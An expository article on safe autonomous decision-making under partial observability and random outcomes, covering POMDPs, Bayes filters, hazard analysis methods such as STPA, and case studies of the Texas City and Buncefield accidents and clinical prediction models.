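# Safe autonomous decision-making under partial observability and stochastic outcomes

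## What the decision-maker cannot see and cannot predict

An autonomous decision-making system chooses actions without waiting for a person to approve each one. Many such systems have sensors that show only part of the situation (partial observability), and the same action in the same situation can lead to different results (stochastic outcomes). Research on making these systems safe draws on operations research, control engineering, artificial intelligence and the safety practice of industries such as oil refining. Its standard mathematical model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), goes back to work Karl Johan Åström published in 1965.

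Two examples recur throughout. One is a system that doses insulin for a patient with diabetes. Every few minutes it receives a glucose reading from a sensor under the skin and sets the rate of a pump. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over years, while too much can leave the patient unconscious within hours. The other is a controller that keeps a flammable liquid at the right level in a tall vessel. A feed pump brings liquid in and an outlet valve lets it out. A transmitter measures the level, but only over part of the vessel's height.

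The *state* is the set of facts that determine what happens next, whether or not the system can see them. For the patient, it includes the true blood sugar, the insulin still active in the body and how strongly the body responds to insulin today. For the vessel, it includes the true level and whether the transmitter works. An *observation* is what the system receives about the state, such as a sensor reading or a patient's answer. An *action* is what the system does, such as setting a pump rate or a valve position. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the system has observed to an action.

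A system's true state can differ greatly from what its sensors show. On March 23, 2005, a crew at BP's refinery in Texas City was restarting a 170-foot distillation tower whose level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. According to the reconstruction in the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) final report of 2007, the liquid stood at 158 feet at 1:04 p.m., while the control screen showed 7.9 feet and falling. Ten minutes later the tower overflowed, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180. An autonomous controller wired to the same transmitter would have received the same reading as the crew.

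### The POMDP, part by part

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought the model from operations research into AI, and named factory process control as one of its uses. The tutorial *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) adds treatment planning in medicine. The model is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). For a much simplified vessel, with invented numbers, the parts look like this:

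- **S**, the states. Let the level be low, normal, high or overflowing, and let the transmitter be either working or stuck at "normal". That makes eight states.
- **A**, the actions: open the outlet valve, close it, or send a technician to read the level off a glass gauge on the vessel's side.
- **T**, the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the level is normal and the valve stays closed for a minute, T might put 0.7 on "normal" and 0.3 on "high", because the feed rate fluctuates. Chance enters the model here.
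- **R**, the reward function. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward of action a in state s: say +1 for each minute at a normal level and −1,000 for an overflow. Somebody has to choose the 1,000.
- **Ω**, the observations the controller can receive: "low", "normal" or "high".
- **O**, the observation function. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o once action a has led to state s′. When the level is high, a working transmitter might read "high" 95% of the time. A stuck one reads "normal" every time.

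The usual aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step into the future. Discounting keeps an infinite sum finite, but it also reduces the weight given to later hazards, which matters for safety. With γ = 0.99 per minute, an overflow 100 minutes away counts only 37% as much as an overflow now.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so S must include everything that matters. If the designer leaves out the condition of the transmitter, the controller treats every repeated "normal" reading as new evidence, and the probability it assigns to a normal level rises while the vessel fills.

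If the controller could see the state directly, Ω and O would be unnecessary and the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). In a POMDP, the controller has only a growing history of readings and actions. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore split the controller into a state estimator and a policy. The estimator turns the history into a *belief* b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every possible state s, and the policy turns the belief into an action. The estimator updates b using Bayes' rule. If the model and the update are correct, past readings add no information about the present state beyond what b already holds.

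Their example is a row of four cells with a goal in the third. The agent can tell only whether it is at the goal. It starts with a probability of one third on each of the other cells and tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. At either end of the row, a move into the wall leaves it where it is. After one move without seeing the goal, the probabilities for cells one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent now has a much better idea of where it is, but no cell except the goal ever reaches zero, because any of the moves may have failed.

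Acting only on the most probable state is simpler but dangerous, because it ignores the other possible states. A vessel that is 98% likely to be at a normal level has the same most probable state as one that is certainly at a normal level, but only the first is worth sending the technician to check. In the POMDP, reading the gauge is an action like any other, which takes a little time and returns a better observation.

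Partial observability makes it harder to compute the best policy. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) note in *Decision-making under uncertainty* that an algorithm can find the policy with the highest expected reward for an MDP in polynomial time, while the general problem for POMDPs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Controllers used in practice therefore rely on approximations.

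### Chance, hidden state and unknown model

A table in the *Intelligent Agents* chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* classifies both medical diagnosis and refinery control as partially observable, single-agent, stochastic, sequential (a decision now affects later ones), dynamic (the world keeps changing while the system computes) and continuous. A crossword puzzle, by contrast, is fully observable and deterministic. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that the labels depend on how the task is defined. Picking a diagnosis from a fixed list of symptoms is a one-off decision, but the task becomes sequential if the system also orders tests and follows the treatment.

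The table omits the distinction between known and unknown environments because that distinction concerns the designer's knowledge, not the environment. In a known environment, the designer has the right outcome probabilities. Adding this distinction gives three kinds of uncertainty, which have different remedies.

*Chance in the outcomes* is the uncertainty that remains when the state and the model are both known. The same dose in the same patient on two similar days produces different glucose curves. More records improve the estimate of how much the curves vary, but they do not reduce the variation.

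*Ignorance of the state* means not knowing the current condition of a particular patient or vessel. Another measurement reduces it. Ten years of plant records do not reduce it directly, because they show how often transmitters stick but not whether a particular one has stuck today.

*Ignorance of the model* is uncertainty about the probabilities in T and O, and about whether S contains the right states. More records reduce this uncertainty if they come from conditions like those the system will meet.

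Most of the literature uses two terms where this scheme has three. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness, and *epistemic* uncertainty is lack of knowledge. The hidden state doesn't fit neatly under either term. Badings and colleagues count partial observability from measurement noise as aleatoric, yet the liquid has a definite height that a technician could go and check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, also finds that noise in observations makes the boundary less clear. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, offer a pragmatic answer. They call uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not, so the label depends partly on the modeler. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*,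 go further and argue that researchers use the two terms for too many different quantities. They start from the decision instead, and measure uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action under one's current beliefs.

Model ignorance is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a risk figure can look precise without accounting for it. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) consider a structure that fails when the load on it exceeds its resistance. Suppose both are normally distributed, resistance with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and load with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The probability of failure is then Φ(−30/√116), or about 0.0027, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. That figure reflects only chance, but nobody knows the means exactly. If mean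 resistance is really 45, the same formula gives about 0.010, nearly four times as much. The answer should therefore be a range of failure probabilities, or a distribution over them. Policies are also vulnerable to this problem. Badings and colleagues warn that the best policy is usually very sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Suppose the vessel controller assigns a 2% probability to the level being high. If the level is high and filling continues, the vessel overflows half the time, causing a loss of 1,000. Pausing to check causes a loss of 1. The expected loss from continuing is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10, ten times the loss from pausing, so continuing is a bad decision even though the vessel doesn't overflow 99% of the time.

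If the technician now reads the gauge and the probability of a high level falls to one in 10,000, continuing has an expected loss of 0.05, compared with 1 for another pause. Continuing is then clearly the right choice, though it will still end in an overflow about once in 20,000 times. By Bickford Smith and colleagues' measure, the check has reduced the controller's uncertainty from 1 to 0.05.

Russell and Norvig illustrate how a rational choice can end badly with a pedestrian who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. Crossing was rational because they define rationality as maximizing expected performance. Maximizing actual performance would require knowing the outcome in advance. They add that a pedestrian who crosses without looking can't be excused for not seeing a truck, since looking was one of the available actions.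 A choice can also be the best one given a belief that is badly wrong, so judging a decision requires checking both whether the belief was well founded and whether the action suited the belief and the stakes.

People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, together with the results. Although the students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, they rated the same decision better when it had turned out well. The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated that study with 692 people and found the effect again.

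Texas City shows the harm this bias can do. In 15 of the 19 startups from April 2000 through the accident, the liquid rose above the transmitter's range, where nobody could tell how much was in the tower. The operators kept the level high to protect the furnace from running dry and, in the CSB's judgment, did not know the danger of too much liquid. Management did not treat any of the 18 earlier startups as abnormal or investigate them. Eighteen startups without an explosion are only weak evidence of safety. If each one had carried an independent 5% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 40% chance of completing all 18 without one.

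### Why the two are worse together

If the system sees the whole state and only the outcomes are random, engineers can group cases by state and action and count how many ended badly. If the state is hidden but each action in a given state always has the same result, a surprising result proves that the system's belief or model was wrong. Both methods fail when the state is hidden and outcomes are random. Engineers cannot group cases by a state that is missing from the record, and a surprise is only weak evidence of an error because chance can also produce it.

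Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the insulin system's glucose sensor reads falsely high for 5% of doses, and that the patient's blood sugar then drops dangerously 40% of the time. After a true reading and a correct dose, it drops dangerously 2% of the time. Out of 10,000 doses, 200 dangerous lows follow a false reading and 190 happen by chance. The record of each case shows a high reading, a dose that suited the reading, and a low. If the dosing rule is also too aggressive for some patients, the lows it causes are mixed in with these.

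A bad sensor needs replacing and a bad rule needs rewriting, but bad luck may require no change if it occurs at an acceptable rate. Engineers who blame the rule when the sensor is at fault will cut everyone's dose and leave many patients with high blood sugar. An independent blood test at the time of each dose would help to distinguish these causes, which is a reason to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

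More of the same data may never reveal an environment's hidden dynamics. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) shows formally that, under partial observability, different hidden dynamics can produce identical observable behavior on every test goal up to a fixed length. Near-perfect performance on those goals therefore does not show that a system has learned the true transition probabilities, unless one can assume more about the problem's structure.

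An action can seem to confirm the wrong belief. At 12:41 p.m. on the day of the Texas City accident, the pressure in the tower jumped because the rising liquid was compressing the gas above it. The crew attributed the jump to overheating at the bottom of the tower, which had happened in earlier startups. They opened a vent valve and the pressure fell, but the tower kept filling.

### Hazard, risk and safety case

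Because outcomes provide so little information, safety engineers consider what could happen as well as what has happened. A *hazard* is a condition that can cause harm, such as a large store of flammable liquid. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so the same hazard can pose a high risk in one plant and a low risk in another. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For example, a safety case for insulin dosing in adults on a hospital ward does not cover children at home.

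A *hazardous scenario* is more specific than a hazard. It is an operating situation, a true state and a decision that together could cause harm. At Texas City the situation was a startup, the state was a tower already filled above the transmitter's range, and the decision was to keep feeding it with the outlet valve shut.

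## Finding the decisions that could cause harm

To find hazardous scenarios before an accident, analysts list the situations a system may meet and work out where each available decision would lead. For an autonomous system, they need to distinguish the true state from the system's estimate of it. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) give a procedure for this in the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. The first two of its eight stages lead to a list of hazardous scenarios.

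In stage 1, the analysts write down what the system will do by itself and define its *operating domain*, the conditions under which its developers can show that it is safe for the system to act alone. For the insulin system, the domain might be adults on a hospital ward who wear one model of sensor. Choosing the level of detail is hard. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose domain includes "walls" and "doors". Some sensors cannot detect a see-through door, so the material matters too. Similarly, "adult patient" does not distinguish someone who is eating from someone fasting before surgery. But every added detail multiplies the combinations to analyze.

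In stage 2, the analysts break each operating scenario into steps, from the event that starts it to its completion. Some steps are *understanding points*, which they phrase as yes/no questions about the surroundings, such as "is the patient's blood sugar rising?" Others are *decision points*, where the system chooses between options, such as whether to give more medication. At each decision point, the analysts list every combination of true state, belief and option, and write down the outcome of each.

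### The full table for an insulin pump

Hawkins and colleagues list four options for an autonomous insulin pump: increase the infusion, decrease it, maintain it or stop the pump. Combined with two possible true states and two possible beliefs, these make 16 cases. They discuss only a few of the cases, but the rest can be worked out from what insulin does. The table assumes the patient has type 1 diabetes and a healthy blood sugar at the start, that "not rising" means steady, and that the pump carries out whatever it decides.

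| Case | Truly rising? | Believed rising? | Option | Outcome | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Increase | Safe | Nothing |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Decrease | High blood sugar | Decision |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Maintain | High blood sugar | Decision |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Stop | Very high blood sugar | Decision |
| 5 | Yes | No | Increase | Safe by luck | Both |
| 6 | Yes | No | Decrease | High blood sugar | Both |
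| 7 | Yes | No | Maintain | High blood sugar | Belief |
| 8 | Yes | No | Stop | Very high blood sugar | Both |
| 9 | No | Yes | Increase | Low blood sugar | Belief |
| 10 | No | Yes | Decrease | Slow climb to high blood sugar | Both |
| 11 | No | Yes | Maintain | Safe by luck | Both |
| 12 | No | Yes | Stop | High blood sugar | Both |
| 13 | No | No | Increase | Low blood sugar | Decision |
| 14 | No | No | Decrease | Slow climb to high blood sugar | Decision |
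| 15 | No | No | Maintain | Safe | Nothing |
| 16 | No | No | Stop | High blood sugar | Decision |

In case 3 the pump correctly detects the rise but does harm by leaving the rate unchanged. So "maintain" is not a neutral choice, and neither is "stop", because a patient whose body makes no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours of a pump stopping. Even the office robot has no neutral option, since it may block a corridor if it stops to wait.

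In cases 7 and 9, the pump applies its dosing rule correctly to a wrong belief, so an engineer who checked only the rule would find no fault in either case. Case 9 is more urgent because it ends in low blood sugar.

Cases 5 and 11 are easy to skip because nobody is hurt. In both, the belief is wrong and the decision is wrong for that belief, but the two errors cancel, so a log of outcomes would show these cases as successes.

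The last column matters because the remedies differ. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and recommends two analyses. In the first, analysts look for errors in the system's picture of the world that could lead to a hazardous decision. In the second, they assume the picture is perfect and look for decisions that would still be undesirable. Cases 7 and 9 would turn up in the first analysis and case 3 in the second.

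The outcomes also vary in severity. Hawkins and colleagues point out that cutting insulin during a spike in blood sugar could be fatal if the patient has other health problems or if no clinician notices. So after listing an outcome like "high blood sugar", the analysts still have to assess how severe it would be given the patient's health and who is monitoring them.

### Why the definition leaves out the belief

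Cases 1 to 4 have the same effects on the patient as cases 5 to 8, and cases 9 to 12 the same as cases 13 to 16. The pump's belief influences which action it picks, but the effect on the patient depends only on the true state and the action. Deleting the belief column therefore reduces the 12 harmful cases to six hazardous scenarios. Cases 3 and 7 become one scenario, which Hawkins and colleagues write roughly as follows: the pump is monitoring the patient's blood sugar, the sugar rises, and the pump maintains the current infusion rate.

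They deliberately exclude the belief because belief states are "merely hypothesised causes of a failure". Excluding it also helps in practice. Suppose a team recorded the hazard as "the pump wrongly believes that blood sugar is steady". Fitting a better sensor would then seem to solve the problem, although a mistake in the dosing rule could harm the patient in the same way. If the team instead records the hazard as a rise in blood sugar without an increase in insulin, it has to deal with every cause it can find.

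The exclusion causes a problem if the team throws away the full table, because testers need its belief column to know which tests to run. With only the six scenarios, they might simulate a rise in blood sugar with accurate readings and never feed the pump a false reading.

### Tracing an unsafe action to its causes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is an older method that starts from the losses people want to prevent. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) describe its four steps in *From Silos to Systems*. Analysts first name the losses, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system they can influence. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls what, through which actions, and what feedback comes back. Next they identify *unsafe control actions*, and finally they look for the circumstances that could produce each one.

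A full description of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the action, how the action is unsafe, the context and the hazard. An example for the pump is "The dosing controller does not provide an increase in infusion while blood sugar is rising, which leads to prolonged high blood sugar." This is nearly the same as the scenario built from cases 3 and 7, and like that scenario, it leaves out the belief.

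The belief comes in at the fourth step, as part of the controller's *process model*, its internal picture of whatever it controls. This model includes more than the current state. A pump might have today's blood sugar exactly right but use last month's figure for how strongly the patient responds to insulin. In POMDP terms, its belief about the blood sugar is correct but its transition function T is wrong, an error that has no column in the table above.

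STPA analysts also consider timing. They ask whether harm could follow from not providing an action, providing it, providing it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or continuing it too long or stopping it too soon. An insulin increase that starts an hour late would still count as "increase" in the table, and so as safe.

An action can be unsafe even when no component fails. In fault tree analysis, engineers work backward from an accident through the failures that could combine to cause it. According to *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), STPA covers a broader set of scenarios, including some in which no component fails. Suppose a patient starts to exercise just after the pump has raised the insulin dose. The sensor measures glucose under the skin, which lags behind glucose in the blood, so the pump responds late. The patient's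 blood sugar drops too low even though the sensor and pump both meet their specifications.

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems. One was an insulin controller under development in Canada that learns its policy from rewards (reinforcement learning) and doses without a human in the loop. Another was a Dutch system that warns clinicians of possible sepsis in premature babies and leaves the decision to them. The researchers found that the main steps of STPA carried over to AI but needed adapting, for example where nobody can easily inspect how a model reaches its output. When a person makes the final decision, that person's mental model needs the same scrutiny. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* lists misleading explanations, excessive trust in automation and mismatches between the clinician's model and the system's among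 the possible causes of unsafe actions.

Such an analysis can produce hundreds of scenarios. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026) studied a radiotherapy machine that adjusts its beam as the tumor moves. It typically takes an X-ray image every three to six seconds, so it has to estimate the tumor's position between images. For tumors that move with breathing, it also tracks the surface of the body. The team's diagram had 12 subsystems and 21 control actions, from which they derived 108 unsafe control actions and 595 causal scenarios. One unsafe action was a therapist adjusting the tracking settings too late, after the beam had repeatedly paused itself.

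Because 595 scenarios were too many to address at once, the hospital's staff rated each from 1 to 10 for how "interesting" it was. A scenario was interesting if existing checks did not cover it, if it was new or specific to the tracking system, or if it was hard to mitigate. The team took 61 forward, and their proposals included systematic tests of how tracking performance changes with the settings. The ratings are a sensible way to look for gaps, but they do not rank scenarios by risk. A common and serious problem could score low because a check for it already exists, even if that check works poorly. Hindmarsh and colleagues also treated the manufacturer's position-monitoring software as a black box, since the hospital controls only its settings. Their analysis therefore does not cover the internal workings of this software, which estimates the hidden state.

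### Texas City, decision by decision

The table's columns also fit the record of the Texas City startup. The times and levels below come from the CSB report. The screen showed the level as a percentage, converted here to the corresponding height.

| Time | True level | Level on screen | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5:00 a.m. | 13.3 ft | 8.95 ft | Stop filling, leave the outlet shut | The day crew inherited a tower filled above the transmitter's range |
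| 9:51 a.m. | Above the range | 8.85 ft | Restart the feed with the outlet shut | The level rose for three hours |
| 11:16 a.m. | 67 ft | 8.65 ft | Light two more furnace burners | The liquid warmed and the reading fell |
| 11:50 a.m. | 98 ft | 8.4 ft | Burn more fuel | The reading kept falling |
| 12:42 p.m. | 140 ft | 8.0 ft | Cut the fuel, begin opening the outlet | Outflow began at 12:59, too late |

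The transmitter measured the buoyancy of a solid body hanging in the liquid, which indicates the level only while the body is partly submerged. Once the body was completely submerged, its buoyancy depended only on the liquid's density, so the reading fell as the liquid warmed and became less dense. The CSB found that the instrument's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower held a different fluid. At the temperature in the base of the tower when it overflowed, a submerged transmitter would have read 78%, as it did shortly before the accident.

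The operator at the control board expected the level to drop as the tower heated up, so the falling reading looked normal. A second, independent high-level alarm should have sounded at about 7.9 feet. It was broken, and the operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had come down. The sight glass for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to read for years.

The flow readings also contradicted the screen. At 10:10 a.m. the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day flowing into the tower and 4,100 flowing out. The outflow figure was wrong, since probably nothing was leaving. Even if it had been right, the tower would have been gaining about 28,000 gallons an hour, enough to raise the level roughly 30 feet. The control system displayed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the balance.

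The wrong belief was only part of the cause, however. The startup procedure called for an automatic outlet valve to hold the level at 50% of the transmitter's range. The operator saw 97%, shut the valve and let the feed run, which would have been risky even if the reading had been correct. According to the CSB, the operator believed the instructions were not to send the heavy product to storage, and wanted a high level, as in earlier startups. This case would count as "both" in the insulin table, because a working transmitter would have corrected the belief but not the practice of starting up with the tower too full.

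The 12:42 decision shows why timing needs its own analysis, because opening the outlet would have looked safe in a table without times. It was the right response to a full tower, and by 1:02 p.m. as much liquid was leaving as entering. But the hot outgoing liquid passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. The contents of the tower expanded and began to boil, and the level at the top kept rising even as the total amount of liquid fell.

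### States that nobody listed

BP and the refinery's previous owner analyzed the unit's hazards in 1993, 1998 and 2003 using hazard and operability studies, in which a team applies guide words such as "more" or "no" to each part of a process. The CSB found that none of these studies identified overfilling that would send liquid through the relief valves and out of the drum beyond them. In a separate review of the relief system, reviewers considered overfilling but dismissed it as not credible because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm. They had in effect ignored every case in which the tower was full but the instruments showed otherwise.

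The industry's guidance gave them little help, because the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice for pressure relief covered 16 causes of excess pressure but not overfilling a vessel with liquid. Yet the refinery's own incident files showed that another tower in the same unit had been overfilled in February 1994, again with a misleading level reading. The 1998 study did not take this into account.

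Some omissions come from simplification. With n yes/no facts about the state and m options, a full table has m × 4ⁿ cases, because each fact can be true or false and the system can believe either. With four options, one fact gives the 16 cases above and ten facts give about 4.2 million. Analysts therefore merge states, which can hide a hazard, as can leaving a state out. In the insulin table, "not rising" means steady, so there is no row for falling blood sugar, when maintaining the infusion can be dangerous. Even case 1 is doubtful if the patient's sugar is rising because they have just eaten to recover from a low, or if a large earlier dose has yet to take effect. If the tube to the patient is kinked, choosing "increase" delivers no insulin, which is one reason pumps need safeguards that do not rely on the dosing decision.

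The table also records each belief only as a yes or a no. A pump that estimates a 55% probability of a rise and one that estimates 99% fall in the same row, though requesting a blood test might be better in the first case. The table leaves out the chance that a given action turns out badly. It helps find hazardous scenarios, but ranking them requires probabilities from another source.

Hawkins and colleagues accept that no one can list every scenario in a complex, open environment. They suggest independent review, simulation and comparison with data from systems already in use. Comparison with such data can start early. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes an analysis that began before the clinic had treated anyone with its new machine, when no one on the team had experience with it, and that drew on the first year of treatments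 as the work went on. For scenarios that remain unlisted, Hawkins and colleagues want systems that can adapt safely to events nobody planned for, which depends partly on recognizing when conditions have left the operating domain.

An unlisted state is especially dangerous for a controller that calculates a belief, because the probabilities must add up to one over the listed states. Suppose a vessel controller lists only "normal" and "low", and initially assigns them equal probability. It then receives a combination of readings that would occur 2% of the time if the level were normal and 0.1% of the time if it were low. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001), or about 95%, that the level is normal. Both explanations are poor, and the vessel may be overfull with its transmitter submerged, but the controller cannot assign that state any probability.

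## Estimating the hidden state and checking the estimate

A controller that keeps a belief revises it in two steps after every action. Together the two steps make up the *Bayes filter*. The *predict* step uses the transition function T to work out where the action a may have led:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The *update* step multiplies each predicted probability by the chance of receiving the observation o in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

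b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · b̄(s′) / Σₓ O(x, a, o) · b̄(x)

Prediction usually spreads the belief over more states, since outcomes are random, and observation usually narrows it again.

Suppose that after the predict step, the vessel controller's estimated probability of a dangerously high level is 2%. Its sensor reads "normal" 95% of the time when the level is normal and 10% of the time when it is high. If the sensor now reads "normal", the update gives 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 for the high level and 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 for the normal one, so the probability of a high level falls to 0.002 / 0.933, or about 0.21%.

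### A sensor that repeats itself

Two more "normal" readings arrive a moment later. If the errors in all three readings are independent, the comparison becomes 0.02 × 0.10³ against 0.98 × 0.95³, and the probability of danger drops to about 0.0024%. But if the sensor stuck after the first reading and is repeating it, the second and third readings add no information, and the probability stays at 0.21%, about 90 times higher.

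That difference can change the decision. With the losses used earlier for the vessel, if the probability of danger is 0.21%, continuing to fill has an expected loss of 1.07, slightly more than the loss of 1 for pausing to check, so the controller pauses. At 0.0024%, the expected loss from filling is only about 0.01, and the controller keeps filling.

A controller can avoid this error if its state includes the sensor's condition, as in the first vessel model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the sensor was stuck at "normal" from the start. The filter now tracks four combinations of level and sensor condition. If the level does not change and every reading is "normal", the probability of danger falls to about 0.025% after four readings, then rises to 1.3% after 100. A working sensor would read something other than "normal" about one time in twenty, so after 100 "normal" readings there is a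 64% chance that the sensor is stuck, and a stuck sensor gives no information about the level.

The 95% and the 10% are themselves estimates. If the sensor actually misses a high level 20% of the time, the danger is twice the calculated figure after one reading and eight times the calculated figure after three independent readings. Badings and colleagues describe POMDPs that replace such figures with ranges, so the controller can plan for the worst values in each range.

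### Common-cause failure

A tank's level gauge froze before the explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in England on December 11, 2005. According to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), fuel was flowing into the tank at 550 cubic meters an hour when the gauge stopped moving at about 3 a.m. The tank should have been full by 5:20, so it took in nearly 1,300 cubic meters while the reading stayed the same. The gauging system could compare the level's intended and actual movement and raise an alarm if they differed. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that this function was apparently not set up correctly for that tank and that the operators had not been using it.

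The tank also had level alarms, but they took their signal from the same gauge, so the stuck gauge disabled them too. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables several sensors or safeguards that people had treated as separate. According to the Joint Research Centre, the gauge had stuck so often that staff used alarm clocks to time the filling. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield* records that it was inoperable.

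Plants often fit three transmitters and act on any reading that two of them share. If each transmitter is faulty 1% of the time and the faults are independent, at least two are faulty together about 0.03% of the time. Now suppose a tenth of the faults have a cause that affects all three at once. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor. The vote then fails about 0.12% of the time, four times as often, mostly because of the shared cause. Going from three to five transmitters barely helps, because the shared cause alone still makes the vote fail 0.1% of the time.

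Identical instruments are especially likely to fail together. Three transmitters set up from Texas City's outdated data sheet would all have shown the same wrong level. A different kind of measurement, such as a radar gauge or a running balance of the liquid entering and leaving, gives better protection. The filter should represent the shared fault as a single state variable that affects all three readings. Multiplying the three probabilities as if the readings were independent would repeat the error made with the stuck sensor.

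### Kalman filters, particle filters and soft sensors

A computer can evaluate the Bayes filter's sums directly when there are only a few states. But a liquid level or a glucose concentration varies continuously, so the sums become integrals that rarely have a simple solution.

The *Kalman filter* computes the belief exactly if the next state is a linear function of the present state and the action, the reading is a linear function of the state, and all the noise is Gaussian. The belief is then always Gaussian, so the filter needs to track only its mean and variance. Suppose the filter predicts a level of 5.0 meters with a variance of 0.04, and the sensor, whose noise has a variance of 0.01, reads 5.3 meters. The *gain* is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. The estimate moves 80% of the way to the reading, to 5.24 meters, and the variance falls to (1 − 0.8) × 0.04 = 0.008.

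The new variance does not depend on the reading. If the sensor had read 9 meters, the estimate would have jumped to 8.2 meters with the same stated confidence, even though a reading so far from the prediction almost certainly means something is wrong. A Gaussian also has only one peak, so it cannot represent a belief that the level is either 8 feet with a good transmitter or above 60 feet with a submerged one.

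A *particle filter* can represent such a belief. It holds perhaps a thousand guesses at the full state, called particles. It moves each one at random according to T, weights it by how likely the observation would be in that state, and then draws a new thousand in proportion to the weights. It does not require linearity or Gaussian noise, but it can miss rare states. In the stuck-sensor example, the initial probability of a high level and a stuck sensor together is 0.02%, so a thousand random particles have an 82% chance of including none in that state. The filter then assigns zero probability to the most dangerous state until a random transition moves a particle into it. Designers can reserve some particles for dangerous states and correct their weights to compensate.

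Both filters need an observation function, which is sometimes impractical to build. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) consider an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Modeling how each position produces an image can be infeasible, so they train a neural network to map each image directly to one of 15 states. Process engineers call a learned estimator of this kind a *soft sensor*. For example, a laboratory might measure a product's composition a few times a day, while the soft sensor estimates it from temperatures, pressures and flows between those measurements.

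A learned estimator learns whatever patterns in its training data predict the answer, including ones that come from the people who collected the data.

### When a missing test is informative

Doctors order tests because they suspect a problem. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* gives the example of a patient with no recorded cholesterol measurement. The doctor probably saw no need for one, so the patient's outlook may be better than that of someone who was tested. In a Bayes filter, "no test" is an observation with its own probability in each state.

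In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether the test was ordered at all was associated with the patient's odds of surviving three years. They compared the timing of the order with the test result for 174 tests, and the timing predicted survival better for 118 of them.

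*Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that on general wards in South Korea, measurements of lactate, a marker of poor circulation, were missing for over 80% of the patients who stayed stable but only 7% of those who deteriorated. With 217 deteriorations in 6,039 cases, the risk of deterioration was at least 14% for a patient with a lactate test and at most 0.4% for one without, before considering the test result.

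Filling the gaps with plausible values can therefore destroy information. Sim and colleagues tested a commercial warning score that assumes a normal value when there is no earlier measurement. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random one who doesn't, was 0.918. The AUROC fell to 0.827 when they instead used a statistical method to predict each missing value from the others. Several of the researchers work for the score's developer, and part of the drop may have occurred because the model was never trained on data filled in this way. But a different model had a similar problem. Guillen-Ramirez, Sanchez-Taltavull and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning*, dropped bilirubin from their infection model because the filled-in values showed the opposite trend to the measured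 ones.

Relying on gaps in testing can also be dangerous. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, logged every prediction that BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, made for 212 patients in an intensive care unit in Bern. Among predictions made within eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if the last lactate test was less than two hours old and 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. A clinician could easily have mistaken the falling score for an improvement. Some of the patients without a recent test may have looked healthier in other ways, but all of these predictions preceded a real failure.

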